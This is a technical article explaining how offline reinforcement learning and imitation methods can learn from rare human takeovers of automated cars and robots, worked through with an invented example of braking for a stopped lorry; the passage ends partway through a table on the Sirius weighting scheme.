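# Learning from sparse human corrections in offline reinforcement learning, with autonomous driving as the main case

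## What does a human correction look like inside an offline training loop?

Offline reinforcement learning trains a decision-making system from recorded data alone, so the system cannot try anything out while it learns. Some of this data comes from robots and automated cars that run under human supervision. The machine acts by itself most of the time, but occasionally a person judges that it is going wrong, takes control for a few seconds and hands it back. The person's actions during those seconds are a human correction. They show how somebody dealt with a situation that the machine was handling badly, which recordings of ordinary good driving seldom contain. Corrections are rare, and this causes most of the difficulty in learning from them.

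In an invented example, a car is driving itself at 15 metres per second (54 km/h) while a driver watches, and a lorry stands in its lane 40 metres ahead. The car plans to brake at 2.5 m/s², which needs 45 metres, so it would hit the lorry at about 5 m/s. Two seconds into the braking, at 10 m/s and with 15 metres left, the driver takes over, brakes at 5 m/s² and stops 5 metres short. The driver then steers round the lorry and switches the automation back on ten seconds after the takeover. The car stores the sensor data, its plans and the driver's actions from thirty seconds before the takeover to thirty seconds after it. *Improving While Deployed* (Ren, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes a real fleet that uses this format.

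### The lorry as a decision problem

We can describe the example in the standard vocabulary, which *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) sets out in full. The *state* s is everything about the scene that affects what happens next, such as the car's speed, the gap and the road surface. The *action* a is a braking and steering command or, in many current systems, a planned path several seconds long. The car drives only the first part of that path before it plans again. The *policy* π(a|s) is the function, here a neural network, that gives the probability of each action in each state. At ten decisions a second, the stored minute has 600 time steps.

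A *reward* r(s, a) scores each step. Suppose it is −1 for a collision and 0 otherwise. The *return* is the sum of rewards over the drive, with later ones shrunk by a discount factor γ at every step, and reinforcement learning looks for the policy with the highest expected return:

J(π) = E[ Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) ]

With γ = 0.99, a collision four seconds away (40 steps) makes the return −0.67, and a safe stop makes it 0.

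The *critic*, or Q-function, Q(s, a), is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy after that. The *advantage* of the action is Q(s, a) minus the policy's average return from the same state. In the lorry example, if the car brakes hard for a tenth of a second, 40 metres out, and then goes back to its weak plan, it still hits the lorry, at 4.2 m/s instead of 5. That single action has almost no advantage. Only a run of such actions prevents the collision, so a method's performance depends a good deal on how it spreads one human signal over many time steps.

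*Behaviour cloning* trains the policy on recorded pairs of states and expert actions to make those actions likely, for example by minimising the sum of −log π(a|s) over the recording. It is ordinary supervised learning and uses no rewards or critics. Most driving policies start from it.

### Why copying errors grow

Supervised learning assumes that the inputs a model receives in use resemble its training data. A driving policy breaks that assumption because its actions determine what it sees next. The drivers in the training data braked early for stationary lorries, so none of them was still travelling at 10 m/s when 15 metres from one. If the policy reaches that state, its output is little better than a guess. This gap between the states in the data and the states the policy reaches is called *distribution shift*.

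Suppose the cloned policy errs with probability ε per step in the states that experts visit, and a drive lasts T steps. If one error never led to another, the expected number of errors would be Tε, or 0.6 for a one-minute drive with ε = 0.001 and T = 600. But a first error may take the car somewhere unfamiliar, where in the worst case it errs at every remaining step. The probability of a first error at step t is at most ε, and that error can lead to up to T − t more. Summing over all t gives roughly T²ε/2. In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) bound the extra cost over the expert by T²ε, and growth of that order does occur in some problems. They cite a sequence-prediction task, due to Kääriäinen, with an exact formula for the expected number of mistakes. For the same ε and T, the formula gives about 126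 mistakes, compared with 0.6 if errors didn't compound.

Their remedy is DAgger, short for dataset aggregation:

1. Train a first policy on recorded expert driving.
2. Run the current policy and record the states it reaches. In early rounds a weighted coin toss may give some of the steps to the expert.
3. Ask the expert for the right action in every one of those states.
4. Add the answers to all earlier data and train the next policy on the whole.
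5. Repeat from step 2, and keep the policy that does best on validation.

The growth becomes linear because ε now measures errors in the states that the policy itself reaches. The error rate therefore can't jump when the policy enters unfamiliar states, and a drive of T steps has about Tε disagreements with the expert. The proof replaces the expert with the learner one time step at a time and adds up the differences. If one wrong action followed by expert driving adds at most u to the cost, the learner's total cost exceeds the expert's by at most uTε.

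The guarantee then depends on u, which is small only if the expert can recover. Forty metres from the lorry, a tenth of a second of weak braking matters very little, since a good driver can still stop comfortably. Seven metres from it at 10 m/s, stopping already requires braking at more than 7 m/s², and another tenth of a second without braking pushes that above 8, near the limit of tyres on a dry road. In such states u can be as large as T, and the advantage over plain copying disappears. The guarantee also assumes that some policy in the class can achieve a low error on the states visited. *Physical AI* (2026), a recent survey, notes in passing that the guarantee does not cover finite data, a point that deserves more weight. The basic finite-data theorem of Ross and colleagues requires on the order of u²T² rounds, which is hundreds of thousands for a one-minute drive.

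DAgger is also awkward for people. Someone who names the right braking force while another controller does the braking gets no feedback from the car, and when control flips back and forth at random the pedals seem to lag. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018), in *HG-DAgger*, therefore let the human decide when to take control (HG stands for human-gated):

1. Train a first policy on recorded expert driving.
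2. Run the current policy while the human watches.
3. When the human judges that the car has left the safe region, they take over completely, bring it back and release it.
4. Add only the human-driven stretches to the data, retrain and repeat from step 2.

Kelly and colleagues tested HG-DAgger on a two-lane road with parked cars to steer around, starting with 10,000 expert labels and adding about 2,000 in each of five further rounds. On a real test car with simulated obstacles, the cloned policy left the road six times and had one collision. DAgger's policy left the road once and had one collision, while HG-DAgger's did neither. The test covered only five obstacle layouts, and Kelly and colleagues treat the result only as a hint. In their simulator, where they had more data, HG-DAgger also learned faster and more steadily. DAgger became unstable in later rounds, perhaps because the expert's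 labels got worse as the expert had less control over the car.

*RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) states that the idea and its linear regret bound stay the same, but *Expert Intervention Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) gives a counterexample. A learner has two choices in the first state. Going left leads to a bad state, where the expert takes over and demonstrates the way out. HG-DAgger keeps only that demonstration, so a policy that always goes left and then copies the way out perfectly has zero training error, even though the expert has to rescue it every time. In the lorry example, the car would learn to brake hard at 15 metres but never learn to start braking earlier.

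The counterexample to the guarantee seems valid, because the linear bound covers only the states in which the human was driving, and the policy also visits others. The problem is probably less severe in practice. The counterexample has no initial demonstrations, whereas Kelly and colleagues start from some, and these would usually cover the first state. A long takeover creates a further mismatch. As *Policy-Calibrated DAgger* (2026) notes, it can carry the system far from anywhere the policy would have gone, although methods of this kind tend to do well in experiments.

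Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, show that the error of cloning with the logarithmic loss can grow linearly rather than quadratically with episode length, without any interaction. This holds if the expert is deterministic, the policy class contains that expert, and one set of network weights is shared across all time steps. They also prove that, without further assumptions, interaction cannot improve on this result when data is measured in expert trajectories. *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning* (2024) counts individual labelled states instead, and shows that interaction does better if the expert can recover from mistakes with little loss. Counting states seems fairer for a driver who corrects only a few seconds in an hour.

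Cars pose a further problem because braking force is continuous. A network can match a discrete choice exactly, but it will always miss a target deceleration of 3.2 m/s² by a little. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, construct problems in which such small errors grow exponentially with the length of the episode, even though the system is stable and the expert is smooth. The result holds for any method that learns a smooth, deterministic policy from expert data alone, including offline reinforcement learning. Policies that commit to several actions at a time can avoid this growth, and so can plain cloning if the expert data are spread widely enough. These are worst cases, and a simulated walking robot with continuous actions showed no such growth in the experiments of Foster and colleagues. They are still a reason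 to want data from off the expert's usual path, which a takeover supplies because it begins wherever the policy has put the car.

### Offline learning and the offline loop

In *online* reinforcement learning, the latest policy acts, is updated based on the result, and acts again. An online learner has to try braking at 2.5 m/s² to learn that it is too little, which is too dangerous to allow behind a real lorry. *Off-policy* methods can also learn from data that older policies collected, though they normally keep collecting more. In *offline* reinforcement learning, as Levine and colleagues define it, the policy is trained on one fixed dataset and doesn't act until training is over.

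The drawback is that any "what if?" question has to be answered from the recorded data. If the car had braked at 3.2 m/s² from the start, it would have stopped at the same spot, 5 metres short, and the driver would not have needed to intervene. A critic can estimate the value of that drive, which is in no log, but critics tend to misjudge actions that nobody tried, and offline training provides no new experience to correct them.

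A company with cars on the road does something in between. It deploys a fixed policy, records driving data, retrains on that data away from the road, tests the result and deploys again. This is the *offline loop*, in which each round is offline but the sequence of rounds is not. The labels for such methods are often used loosely. Many methods called "offline" collect new data between rounds. An older literature separated "pure" from "growing" batch learning for this reason, but the terms never quite caught on. The label "online" is no more reliable. Spencer and colleagues use it for their method, yet in their tests they ran a fixed policy, gathered a batch and retrained, much as a fleet would.

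The difference matters when reading results. Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025) tested *MILE*, a method for learning from takeovers on robot tasks, in one experiment with a single round of 15 episodes and another with 20 rounds of one episode each. With 20 rounds, the policy has twenty chances to make new mistakes and have someone correct them, whereas with a single round it can learn only from what is already in the log. A car maker that releases an update every few months is much closer to the single-round case.

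### What a takeover log contains

For robots, Korkmaz and Bıyık write each time step of the log as (s, a_r, a_h, s′), where s is the state, a_r is the robot's action, a_h is the human's action and s′ is the next state. The human's action is undefined wherever nobody took over. A learner can draw six kinds of signal from such a record and whatever the driver or the company adds afterwards. The counts below are for the lorry and use a six-second pre-takeover window.

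| Signal | Share of the 600 steps | What a learner could take from it |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective actions | 100, of which 20 are braking | What a person did in a state that the policy had led to |
| Moment of onset | 1 | By this point the driver no longer trusted the policy to cope |
| Pre-takeover window | 60 | Roughly where the mistake lies, but not the right action |
| Stretches without a takeover | 440, plus hours that the car never stored | The driving was acceptable, or at least nobody objected |
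| Stated reason | One label, often none | What was at fault: the braking, say, and not the choice of lane |
| Outcome | One result | Whether the episode ended safely, with the driver in control |

All but the fourth are sparse. The stored minute makes them look more frequent than they are, because the car keeps it only when a takeover has occurred. If the driver takes over once an hour, corrections make up 100 steps in 36,000, or about 0.3 per cent. They are far more common in robot experiments. *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of eight people supervising simulated robot arms, in which about 40,000 of some 200,000 recorded steps, or 20 per cent, came from human interventions. A method that works with that share of corrections may not work when they make up only 0.3 per cent of the data.

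The corrective actions are the only actions in the log that are better than the policy's, but they are not necessarily good. Teegavarapu and colleagues used a separately trained critic to score the corrective actions of their eight participants. The actions scored worse than ordinary demonstrations from similar people and often conflicted with the solution the robot eventually learned. Similarly, braking at 5 m/s² was right at 15 metres, but a car that learned to brake that hard routinely would be uncomfortable for passengers and dangerous for drivers behind it. Luo and colleagues use a similar example, a safety driver who slams on the brakes just before a crash, to argue that the policy should learn to avoid needing the rescue.

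The moment of onset carries different information, because people can often tell that something is wrong without knowing the best way to fix it. In the robot-arm data, the critic rated the robot's current action about equally well whether or not a person stepped in. The takeovers differed in the preceding stretch, when progress had stalled or gone backwards. The onset therefore points to an earlier mistake, which may be seconds old, and one would look for it in the pre-takeover window. For the lorry, the policy went wrong at least two seconds before the driver moved. It is unclear how closely drivers resemble people watching a robot arm, but Ren and colleagues also describe both late takeovers and unnecessary ones on the road.

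The long stretches without a takeover are the only plentiful signal, and HG-DAgger throws them away. Korkmaz and Bıyık give a precise account of what they might be worth. In their model, a person with a preferred action a_h takes over with probability

Φ( Q(s, a_h) − E[Q(s, a_r)] − c )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, the expectation runs over what the person *expects* the robot to do, and c is the effort of stepping in. If nobody takes over, the robot's expected action was probably not worse than the human's by much more than c. That is weak evidence at any one step, but there are a great many steps. It also depends on c and on the person's expectations, and the log records neither. A driver who is content with the car and one who has stopped paying attention leave the same trace.

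There is some evidence that these stretches help. Spencer and colleagues taught a one-tenth-scale car to take a sharp corner. Their method copied the corrections, but it also marked the last 15 steps before a takeover as bad and the steps well before it as good enough. HG-DAgger, which only copied the corrections, stopped colliding after fewer expert samples (223 against 311). But its steering ended up about 60 per cent jerkier, probably because its new data consisted almost entirely of abrupt recoveries. The test covered only one small car on one corner, but the explanation is plausible, since a policy trained only on rescues has no data showing that calm driving was fine.

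A stated reason for the correction would resolve much of the ambiguity in the other signals. "Braked too late" rules out a steering fault, and "I wanted a different exit" means the car did nothing wrong. But giving a reason takes effort from the driver, and none of the algorithms above takes one as input.

The lorry log ends without a collision because the driver intervened. A careless labelling rule would label the whole minute a success, including the weak braking. We can calculate that the policy would have hit the lorry at about 5 m/s, but the calculation is this easy only because the lorry was standing still.

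## What can offline reinforcement learning do with a few corrections?

Behaviour cloning gives every recorded step the same weight, so corrections that make up 2 per cent of the data have about 2 per cent of the influence. Offline reinforcement learning can avoid this by favouring rare actions that led to better results. However, most such methods rely on a critic, which can make large errors when trained on a fixed log.

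### How a critic learns, and how it fails

The return from any step is the reward at that step plus γ times the return from the next one. If the policy always takes the action with the highest value, the critic should therefore satisfy

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[ max_a′ Q(s′, a′) ]

where s′ is the next state. Training turns this into a regression. For each recorded transition (s, a, r, s′), the algorithm computes a target y = r + γ max_a′ Q(s′, a′), usually with a slightly older copy of the network. It then adjusts the network to reduce (Q(s, a) − y)². Many rounds of this carry the effect of a late event, such as a collision, back to the steps that led to it.

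The regression covers only the actions in the log, but the maximum is taken over every possible action. Suppose returns lie between −1 and 1, and that for one state the log contains 98 cases of "keep speed", each with a return of 0, and two cases of "brake", both corrections, each with a return of 0.6. Nobody swerved in this state, but the network still outputs a value for swerving, say 0.9.

The maximum then selects swerving, although no evidence supports that choice. The error also spreads backwards, contributing 0.89 to the target for the previous step and 0.60 four seconds earlier. An online learner would soon discover the error by swerving, but an offline learner can't discover it this way because it can't try the action.

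This can happen even if the network's estimates aren't too high on average, because taking the maximum selects whichever ones are. Suppose a car chooses among 4,096 equally good paths, and the estimates have independent random errors. The highest estimate will exceed the true value by about 3.6 standard deviations. Real errors are correlated, which reduces the effect but doesn't eliminate it.

Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, named the problem *extrapolation error*. They trained a standard actor-critic algorithm, in which one network (the actor) chooses actions and another (the critic) scores them, on fixed data from a simulated hopping robot. In one test, the data came from an expert, but the actor soon chose different actions, which the critic scored too highly. In another, two copies trained together on identical data,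 but only one controlled the robot. The other did much worse in every trial. The expert test is more worrying for a car maker because its logs consist mostly of competent driving.

Their remedy trains a second model to propose actions similar to those in the log, and the critic chooses only among these proposals. They prove that, for finite problems without randomness, a simple version does at least as well as the policy that produced the data. In the example, the remedy rules out swerving. It allows braking only if the second model, trained on 98 cases of another action and two of braking, ever proposes braking.

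### Copying the better actions more

*Advantage-weighted regression* avoids the maximum altogether. Peng, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Advantage-Weighted Regression*, start from a constrained problem: find the policy with the highest expected advantage that stays within a fixed distance of μ, the policy that produced the data. They measure distance by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The solution is

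π*(a|s) ∝ μ(a|s) exp( A(s, a) / β )

where A is the advantage and β, the *temperature*, comes from the constraint. To fit a network to this solution, one maximises the sum of exp(A/β) log π(a|s) over the log, which is behaviour cloning with a weight on each step. An action that never occurs in the log has μ = 0 and can't gain any probability. A high temperature gives something close to plain cloning, and a low one concentrates on the best logged action.

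In the example the average return is 0.012, so braking has an advantage of 0.588 and keeping speed has one of −0.012. With β = 0.1 the weights are about 358 and 0.89. The probability of braking is then

2 × 358 / (2 × 358 + 98 × 0.89) ≈ 89%

Without a cap on the weights, two corrections outweigh 98 ordinary cases. But very large weights can destabilise training, so Peng and colleagues cap them at 20. With that cap, the share of braking falls to 40 / (40 + 87), or about 32 per cent. Using their temperature of β = 0.05 raises this only to 34 per cent, because the corrections already have the maximum weight. Corrections would have to make up about 4 per cent of the cases in this state for the policy to brake half the time. At β = 0.1, all actions with an advantage above 0.3 get the same weight, so one that prevented a crash may count no more than one that prevented an uncomfortable stop.

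Braking a third of the time is a strange policy for a car. If the network outputs a single deceleration instead of a probability for each option, the result is even stranger, because the regression averages the options. With a correction of 5 m/s², the car would brake at about 1.6 m/s², which nobody ever chose. *Max-Q Selective Imitation for Human-in-the-Loop Online Robot Learning* (2026) makes the related criticism that, on data that mix corrections with the policy's own actions, advantage weighting keeps pulling the policy between the two, even after the policy has improved.

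The method has worked well on fixed data. Peng and colleagues used a million recorded steps for each of several simulated control tasks, and their policies equalled or beat the ones that had generated the data. Plain behavioral cloning often beat the standard critic-based algorithms. But the datasets came from trained policies and included a reward for every step, so these results don't test learning from rare corrections.

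### Making the critic cautious

Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, keep a critic that scores all actions but change its training. In the basic version, the critic minimises

α ( E_{a∼π}[Q(s, a)] − E_{a∼log}[Q(s, a)] ) + ½ E[ (Q(s, a) − y)² ]

The first part lowers the estimates for actions that the policy favours and raises them for actions in the log. If the critic has a separate entry for every action, setting the derivative to zero gives

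Q(s, a) = y − α ( π(a|s) / p(a|s) − 1 )

where p(a|s) is the action's share of the log in that state. Swerving has a share of zero, so nothing holds its estimate up, and the policy soon drops it. Kumar and colleagues prove that for a large enough α, the critic's estimate of the policy's average value in a state is, with high probability, no higher than the true value. Estimates for individual actions can still be too high.

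Corrections are rare almost by definition, so the formula penalises them heavily. If the policy brakes half the time, the penalty on braking is α(0.5/0.02 − 1) = 24α, while the estimate for keeping speed goes up slightly. If the policy changes gradually, it settles where the two estimates are equal. With α = 0.1 it brakes 14 per cent of the time, and with α = 1 only 3 per cent, which is almost the same as cloning. With α = 0.01 it always brakes.

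| Method | Keep speed | Brake | Swerve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 98% | 2% | 0% |
| Maximum over all actions | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Advantage weighting, β = 0.1 | 11% | 89% | 0% |
| Advantage weighting, β = 0.1, weights capped at 20 | 68% | 32% | 0% |
| Conservative Q-learning, α = 0.01 | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Conservative Q-learning, α = 0.1 | 86% | 14% | 0% |
| Conservative Q-learning, α = 1 | 97% | 3% | 0% |

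Every remedy removes the swerve. They differ enormously on braking, and the difference comes more from the settings than from the choice of method.

Conservative Q-learning often reached two to five times the return of earlier methods in its original tests, and it beat cloning on several human-generated datasets. But *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) mixed expert and random data for two simulated walking tasks, and the method's performance fell as the share of random data grew. The fall may be gentler for cars, because a policy's everyday driving is far better than random, but the learned policy would still be pulled towards the behaviour that makes up most of the data.

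### The best action in the log

Kostrikov, Nair and Levine (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning*, never evaluate an action outside the log. Their method has three parts:

1. Train a network V(s) by minimising E[ w (Q(s, a) − V(s))² ] over logged actions, where w is τ if Q(s, a) is above V(s) and 1 − τ if it is below.
2. Train the critic by minimising E[ (r + γV(s′) − Q(s, a))² ].
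3. Obtain the policy by advantage weighting, as above.

The setting τ determines how much weight good actions get in V. At τ = 0.5, V is the average value of the logged actions, and as τ approaches 1, V approaches the value of the best logged action. Setting τ close to 1 therefore replaces the maximum over all actions with an approximate maximum over the logged ones.

For the example state, V is 0.012 at τ = 0.5, 0.027 at 0.7, 0.09 at 0.9 and 0.40 at 0.99. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes 0.7 as a balance between using the best observed actions and avoiding noise, but at 0.7 the two corrections have almost no effect on V. A higher τ gives them more effect, but *Improving and Benchmarking Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2023) found that a high setting cut the method's total benchmark score by 16 per cent.

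The choice of τ has little effect on what the policy does in this state, because V cancels out of the weights unless the cap applies. It mainly affects earlier states, because the critic passes V back to them. The new policy, which brakes 89 per cent of the time, would earn about 0.54 here, but with V at 0.027, the critic would assign almost no value to reaching this state.

This backward flow of value is the best argument for using a critic. Kostrikov and colleagues show that it lets a policy combine the good parts of different recordings, and that methods without it do badly on maze tasks that require this. A car could in principle combine the approach from one drive with the braking from another, even if no single drive contained both.

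### When the good outcomes were luck

In the example so far, braking has had a true value of 0.6. Suppose instead that it gives 0.6 half the time and −1 the other half, because a driver behind sometimes fails to stop. Its true value is then −0.2, worse than keeping speed. With two logged cases, there is a one in four chance that both turn out well. If they do, advantage weighting would train the car to brake 89 per cent of the time, making it more dangerous.

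More data fixes this only if the method averages outcomes before computing the weights. If each step's weight comes from its own return, the good cases get weights of e⁶ ≈ 403 relative to keeping speed, and the bad ones get weights near zero. The average is about 200, so even with unlimited data in the same proportions the policy would brake 80 per cent of the time. If a critic first averages the outcomes to −0.2, the policy brakes only 0.3 per cent of the time. Peng and colleagues acknowledge a bias of this kind when a single recorded return stands in for an average, though they found that the method worked in practice. Kostrikov and colleagues use separate networks for V and Q to avoid this bias, so that the preference for high values applies to the choice of action while good and bad luck average out.

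Two cases are too few for a reliable average. A more cautious approach subtracts a penalty that depends on how often the action appears in the log, as in the algorithm that *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?* (2022) analyses. Such penalties typically shrink in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of cases. If the penalty is c/√n, braking scores 0.6 − 0.71c and keeping speed scores −0.10c, so braking wins only if c is below 0.99. For returns between −1 and 1, a standard 95 per cent confidence bound (Hoeffding's inequality) has c ≈ 2.4. A learner using that bound would keep speed despite both corrections, but with nine equally good corrections it would brake. Pooling corrections from a whole fleet would therefore help, provided that someone can recognise which situations are alike.

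Showing the learner the same corrections more often is no substitute for collecting more. HIL-SERL, a widely used system for training robots with human help, stores corrections in two buffers, one with the robot's own experience and one with demonstrations (*UniIntervene++*, 2026). According to *SLOPE* (2026), which uses the same scheme, each training batch takes half its samples from each buffer. If the second buffer held only the two braking cases for this state, and each buffer supplied half the samples, braking would rise from 2 to 51 per cent of the training data, and V at τ = 0.7 would rise from 0.027 to 0.425. The corrections would then have much more influence on V, but there would still be only two of them, and the effect of any luck in those two cases would grow too.

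An attentive driver brakes because braking seems better than what the car is doing, so the good results that follow are also less likely to be luck. None of the formulas above uses this fact. By contrast, some methods weight a step by whether a person was driving rather than by its estimated value, and others give the policy an advantage label as an extra input.

### Which action to record at a takeover

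All of this assumes the log is correct. During a takeover, each time step has two actions that could be logged, the one the policy proposed and the one the driver performed. A transition for training the critic must contain the driver's action, because that action produced the reward and the next state. The driving algorithm in *Human-in-the-Loop Deep Reinforcement Learning with Application to Autonomous Driving* (2021) stores the driver's action, along with a flag that marks human control. *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (2025) keeps essentially the same record for robots.

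Recording the policy's action in place of the driver's reverses the lesson of a correction. If the logger saves the policy's output in all 100 cases of the example, the data contain 100 cases of "keep speed", with an average return of 0.012, and none of "brake". The critic then attributes the driver's good results to "keep speed", the action the driver rejected, and methods that stay within the log cannot choose braking. The mistake is easy to make in a car that keeps computing plans while a person drives.

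It is even easier to store the wrong action with an outcome when plans last several seconds. Suppose the car in the lorry example commits to a 3.2-second plan and the driver takes over after two seconds. The car has carried out 20 steps of its plan, and the driver supplies the other 12. The outcome should be stored with that mixed sequence, because the full plan would have ended quite differently.

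Even with a correct log, the critic and policy updates in an actor-critic algorithm can conflict, as *Pre-trained Transformer-Enabled Strategies with Human-Guided Fine-Tuning for End-to-end Navigation of Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) points out. The critic learns from the human's action, say braking at 5 m/s², but the policy is updated using the critic's estimate for the policy's own action, say 2.5 m/s². The correction may have taught the critic little about actions like that one. One solution is to add an imitation term for the human-driven steps, as *Prioritized Experience-based Reinforcement Learning with Human Guidance for Autonomous Driving* (2021) does. *HAIM-DRL* (2024) stores both actions and trains the critic to rate the human's above the vehicle's, which requires no reward from the environment. For that method, the log should also include the policy's proposed action, in a separate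 field.

Even with perfect records, the critic overvalues the policy's mistakes because the returns that follow them include the effect of the driver's rescue. *ReF-HIL* (2026) notes that successes reached through human recovery can raise the estimated value of the errors before them. In the lorry log, the weak braking therefore has a return of 0, the same as early, competent braking, instead of −0.67. If the reward covers only collisions, offline training on this log will not teach the car to brake earlier. The reward also needs a penalty for requiring a rescue.

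### Results on driving data without corrections

Two recent studies of offline reinforcement learning for driving give some idea of what a critic adds to behavior cloning and how much it depends on the data, though neither study uses takeovers.

In *Pseudo-Expert Regularized Offline RL for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Noguchi and Yamamoto (2025) trained a network that takes only camera images as input and selects one of 4,096 possible paths. They collected data in NeuroNCAP, a simulator that renders realistic images from recorded drives, by running imitation-trained policies with random noise added to the paths. The dataset therefore included many collisions. The reward was −10 for a collision or for leaving the road or route, plus a small penalty at every step for deviating from human driving.

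To control extrapolation error, they added an imitation term to the policy's training. For each state, they took the two nearest points on the human driver's recorded route, interpolated between the paths from those points, and trained the policy towards whichever of the 4,096 options was closest to the interpolated path. This "pseudo-expert" is rather like an automatic correction at every time step.

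They then ran closed-loop tests on 137 ordinary scenes and 20 dangerous ones. In these tests, the policy's own actions determine its next inputs. All the policies in the table below use the same type of network, VADv2.

| Training | Collisions, ordinary scenes | Route completed, ordinary scenes | Collisions, dangerous scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard imitation | 73.0% | 34.1% | 65.9% |
| Imitation of the pseudo-expert only | 66.4% | 31.8% | 38.2% |
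| Offline RL with the pseudo-expert | 51.1% | 52.8% | 29.9% |
| Offline RL, imitating the recorded actions instead | 69.3% | 16.0% | 17.9% |
| Offline RL with the pseudo-expert, half the data from random driving | 35.8% | 72.0% | 74.7% |

The fairest comparison is between the second and third rows, since both use the pseudo-expert. Reinforcement learning cut the collision rate by 8 percentage points in dangerous scenes and 15 in ordinary ones, and the car got further along its route. Without the imitation term, the collision rate in dangerous scenes was 87.3 per cent, worse than with standard imitation, as expected from extrapolation error. The policy in the fourth row has the fewest collisions in dangerous scenes but completes only a sixth of the route in ordinary ones.

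These gains are real, but they depend heavily on which policies generated the data. With the algorithm and reward fixed, changing only those policies moved the collision rate in dangerous scenes from 28 to 83 per cent. Noguchi and Yamamoto suggest that in very random data, driving straight on looks good compared with pointless swerves, so the trained policy fails to stop when it should. They don't report how much the results vary across repeated training runs, and even their best-balanced policy crashed in half of the ordinary scenes. Unlike their dataset, a fleet's log would contain very few collisions, partly because drivers take over in time to prevent them.

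In *Beyond Policy Support*, Selim, Cipriani and Johansson (2026) use 744,832 transitions from logs of real driving in the nuPlan dataset. Their critic scores a whole 3.2-second path at once, which suits cases like the lorry, where no single action has much advantage. To limit overestimation, they train five critics and use the mean of their scores minus the standard deviation.

Their main idea concerns other traffic. Suppose the logged car waited while another car passed, and the policy proposes pulling out instead. Pulling out is common in the data, so a check on the car's path alone finds nothing unusual. What the data lack is pulling out while the other car keeps coming. Selim and colleagues call this *interaction distribution shift* and define it as

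Δ = log p(others' motion | s, logged path) − log p(others' motion | s, proposed path)

The method estimates Δ with two classifiers that learn to tell logged paths from the policy's proposals. The first takes the path and the other vehicles' recorded motion as input, and the second takes only the path. Subtracting the second score from the first removes the effect of the path itself being unusual. Comparing the result for the logged and proposed paths gives the estimate of Δ, which is exact if the classifiers are perfect. Training then penalises proposals with a large Δ.

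The nuPlan benchmark scores each planner out of 100. In the table, the first number is for traffic that replays its recorded motion and the second is for traffic that reacts to the car.

| Method | Val14 | Test14-Hard | Test14-Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 89.8 / 82.4 | 78.4 / 68.2 | 92.0 / 82.7 |
| Offline RL without the interaction penalty | 89.4 / 83.4 | 78.8 / 70.1 | 90.7 / 83.0 |
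| Offline RL with the interaction penalty | 91.3 / 84.3 | 78.3 / 72.9 | 93.3 / 86.3 |

Without the penalty, offline reinforcement learning scored between 1.2 points below cloning and 1.9 points above it. With the penalty, the gain over cloning reached 4.7 points in reactive traffic. The scores are averages over ten checkpoints taken 2,000 training steps apart, with standard deviations of up to about 2 points. They don't measure how much results vary between training runs. Selim and colleagues also used the policy to drive a full-size truck on a snowy test track, but they reported only qualitative results.

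On InterPlan, a benchmark of difficult interactions, Selim and colleagues' method had the best overall score (62.7, against 61.8 for the next best) and did well with jaywalking pedestrians. But it scored only 51.8 in the "nudge around" category, which sounds closest to steering round a stopped lorry, while a planner trained purely by imitation scored 73.0. Selim and colleagues don't explain the gap, and the two planners differ in more than the penalty. Still, a method that discourages rare combinations of manoeuvre and traffic could well discourage nudging around an obstacle. This may be the most relevant result for corrections, since a driver's correction is often a rare combination too.

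## How much weight should a correction get when it is imitated?

The simplest way to use a correction is to copy it, which doesn't require a critic to estimate the correction's value. The frames that a person drove are marked in the log and count for more in the cloning loss, but someone still has to choose how much more.

Suppose a log has 10,000 frames and people drove 200 of them, or 2 per cent. For the corrections to make up half the loss, each corrective frame must count 49 times as much as any other frame, because 200 × 49 = 9,800, the number of other frames. With 100 corrective frames in 36,000, as in the once-an-hour example, the factor is 359. The weighting also applies to drivers' mistakes. If 20 of the 200 corrective frames show bad driving, a factor of 49 raises their share of the loss from 0.2 to 5 per cent. At ten frames a second, the 200 frames cover only 20 seconds of driving,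 so half the loss would depend on perhaps two takeovers.

The weight matters most where recordings conflict. In the earlier example with 98 cases of "keep speed" and two of "brake", weighting the braking cases by 49 raises the cloned policy's probability of braking from 2 to 50 per cent. If the log contains only corrections for a state, such as 15 metres from the lorry at 10 m/s, nothing contradicts them and a flexible enough network would fit them at any weight. The weight then mainly affects how quickly and accurately the network learns them.

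*Human-in-the-Loop Imitation Learning using Remote Teleoperation* (Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues, 2020) introduced the fifty-fifty rule as *intervention-weighted regression*, which takes half of each training batch from human-controlled frames and half from the rest. Unlike HG-DAgger, the method keeps the robot's own frames, so that the new policy stays close to the old one and tends to reach the states where people have shown it what to do.

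In one test, a simulated arm had to thread a rod through a ring. With Mandlekar and colleagues' method, three rounds of corrections from one operator raised its success rate from 58 to 87 per cent. HG-DAgger reached 75 per cent, as did a version that kept all the frames but didn't reweight them. The method still reached 87 per cent when trained on the data HG-DAgger had collected, so the gain came from the training rather than the data. Collecting all the corrections in a single round worked about as well on this task, and about 7 per cent worse on a longer coffee-making task. That is encouraging for a fleet that is updated only a few times, although corrections were far more plentiful here than they are on the road.

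### Sirius: a weight for each class of data

Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues (2023), in *Robot Learning on the Job*, refined the rule in a system they call Sirius. It divides the frames into four classes and gives each class c the weight

w(c) = P*(c) / P(c)

where P(c) is the class's share of the data and P*(c) is its intended share of the training. The table applies their settings to an invented log.

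| Class | Share of data | Intended share | Weight |
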